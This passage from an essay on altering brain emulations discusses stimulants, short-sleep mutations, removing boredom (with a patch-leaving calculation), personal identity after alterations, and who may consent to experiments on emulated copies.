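*The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that the stimulants amphetamine and methylphenidate help healthy people remember what they learned earlier. But greater effort or caution does not necessarily improve judgement. In *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Decision Making in Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, children with the disorder bet about 70 per cent of their points on a gambling task after a placebo and 61 per cent after methylphenidate. They chose the more likely colour 80 per cent of the time on the placebo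 and 81 per cent on the drug. Children without the disorder chose it 93 per cent of the time.

A simulated stimulant limited to one brain region might avoid some of these problems. But employers would have to check the work itself, because an emulation on the drug could look more diligent while producing less.

### People who need little sleep

The best evidence that the need for sleep could be reduced without harm comes from families with rare mutations that lower it. *Total Wake*, a review, reports that people with familial natural short sleep feel rested after four to six hours and show none of the usual signs of chronic sleep loss. Two carriers of a mutation in the gene DEC2 averaged 6.25 hours. *The new science of sleep* gives a higher range, 6 to 6.25 hours, and reports that researchers have found no cognitive deficits in natural short sleepers so far. *Circadian Regulation in Diurnal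 Mammals* reports that short sleepers are more resilient to stress than their relatives and have fewer symptoms of depression.

An emulation that slept five hours instead of eight would be awake for 19 hours a day instead of 16, a gain of almost a fifth. This makes short sleep a more promising target than eliminating sleep, which no known mutation does safely.

Copying the benefit may be harder than copying the mutation. DEC2 controls the activity of other genes, and gene activity first appears at level 7 of Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. With a coarser model, engineers would need to know how the mutation eventually affects neurons and make those changes directly. Another of the mutations alters a noradrenaline receptor, which is closer to what a level 5 or 6 model might include. Mice with that mutation slept only about 55 minutes less than other mice, so the same change can have different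 effects in different brains.

Short sleepers have also had their mutations since conception, so their brains developed with them, whereas an emulation of a 40-year-old would get the change all at once. Selection skews the evidence too, because researchers looked for people who slept little and felt well, while anyone who slept little and felt terrible would be diagnosed with insomnia.

### A worked example: removing boredom

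Suppose engineers removed boredom from an emulated historian who searches archives. She would still have curiosity, ambition and deadlines, so she wouldn't stay at one desk forever. But she would do several useful things less often.

| What a bored person does | What the historian might do instead | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a task that has stopped being productive | Keeps searching an almost empty archive | An estimate of what the next hour is worth |
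| Notices that her attention has slipped | Turns pages without taking them in | An alarm linked to activity in attention circuits |
| Looks for work that matters more to her | Stays on a pointless project | A regular review of her goals |
| Tries something unfamiliar | Asks the same questions for decades | A fixed share of time for new subjects |
| Finds a quicker way to do a dull job | Copies every reference by hand | A prompt after many repetitions |

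The first substitute is the easiest to specify. Ecologists have studied a similar problem in animals deciding when to leave a patch of food. In 1976 Eric Charnov showed that an animal should leave when the rate at which it gets food from the patch drops below the average rate it could get elsewhere, counting travel time.

Suppose the historian finds ten useful documents in her first hour at an archive and 20 per cent fewer in each hour after that, and that moving to another archive takes an hour. After n hours of searching, her average is

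documents per hour = 50 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) ÷ (n + 1)

The average is 6.0 if she leaves after two hours, 6.1 after three and 5.9 after four, so three hours is best. If she stays for twenty hours, it drops to 2.4. A program could track her results and signal when to move.

It could do so only because someone had decided that documents were what counted. No program could estimate whether she would be happier as a sculptor without knowing what she valued, and her boredom with history would help her learn what that was.

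She might also ignore the program. The surgeon Paul Brand faced this problem with patients who had lost the ability to feel pain, mostly from leprosy, and who injured themselves without noticing. He and his colleagues built sensors that warned of dangerous pressure with a sound or light, but patients often ignored the warnings. When the team used a painful electric shock instead, patients switched the system off when they wanted to do something that would trigger a shock. Brand concluded that a substitute for pain had to hurt and had to be out of the patient's control.

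The engineers might face the same choice with a substitute for boredom. If the signal were pleasant or neutral, the historian could ignore it and stay in her archive. If it were unpleasant enough to make her leave, it would be very similar to boredom. The engineers could instead connect the signal directly to her actions, but then she would walk out of archives without wanting to.

Reducing boredom is more promising than removing it. Engineers could raise the point at which an emulation gets bored, or reduce its boredom only during tasks it had agreed to finish. They would have to do this without making everything less rewarding. An emulated historian who no longer cared about missing a concert would complain less about working in an archive, but she might not care about making a discovery either.

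### When the result is someone else

By Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, a model no longer emulates a brain if any of the rules by which that brain works are changed. Their looser standard, that a model should stay within the range of what the original might have done, is more useful here. If the historian used to give up on a dull archive after two to five hours, an emulation that usually lasted five hours would be within her range, but one that lasted a month would not.

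Failing that standard does not make the emulation a different person. An emulation cured of its original's dyslexia would be a less faithful copy, but few people would consider it someone else. People also remain themselves, in the ordinary sense, when they take antidepressants.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever we call the result. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as a memory of an experience or an intention that is later carried out. It is strong if the number of links that hold from one day to the next is at least half the number in the life of almost any actual person. Continuity requires only an overlapping chain of strong connections. As a rough illustration, if each alteration preserves 90 per cent of the links, 48 per cent of the original links remain after seven alterations (0.9⁷).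 Each version is strongly connected to the one before, but the last is not strongly connected to the first. A thousand alterations that each preserved 99.9 per cent would leave 37 per cent.

Counting links does not show which ones matter most. The historian's friends might accept a more patient version of her but not one without her sense of humour. Kent (2019) adds in *Replication Ethics* that scientific discoveries might change how people think about identity, much as DNA changed how they think about fatherhood. Until then, the point at which she becomes someone else is partly a decision, and she has a better claim to make it than her employer does.

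### Who may consent

Shulman's method depends on deleting the copies that turn out badly. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) argues that people should judge the treatment of an emulation by analogy with the original. In a passage that Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes, he writes that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is just as cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail.

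By the same reasoning, a mentally ill copy would be a patient. Sandberg, quoted by BioEdge, says that if nobody may switch off a biological person who is mentally ill, nobody may switch off an emulation in the same condition. If engineers tried 1,000 variants and 900 were impaired, they would have to support 900 people with little prospect of a cure. They could pause them instead, but a pause with no plan to restart would be hard to distinguish from deletion. The problem could arise before anyone tried to improve an emulation, since Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations as an ethical issue in choosing between models.

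Perhaps the volunteer could consent in advance. Hanson notes in his reply to Shulman that copies can agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. A copy made just after the volunteer signed would remember signing and have the same reasons for it, so this consent is better than a stranger's. But people in medical experiments can normally withdraw at any time, and an alteration can change the person who would have to withdraw. A copy in unexpected distress might want to stop even though the volunteer had promised to continue. A copy that had lost its capacity for boredom might happily agree to another year of tests, but its agreement would be partly a product of the experiment.

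Someone else could decide for copies that cannot decide for themselves. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay by Martine Rothblatt, points out that parents can already consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. The person who consents must put the patient's interests ahead of the experiment's success. An employer who wants a faster worker could hardly claim to do that.

An unaltered copy of the volunteer might be a better guardian, because it would share the volunteer's values and could compare the altered copy with itself and stop the trial. But Alexander points out that an economy of emulations needs very few willing people, because it can copy the 1 per cent who accept something that horrifies everyone else. An employer could therefore choose a volunteer whose unaltered copies would never object.
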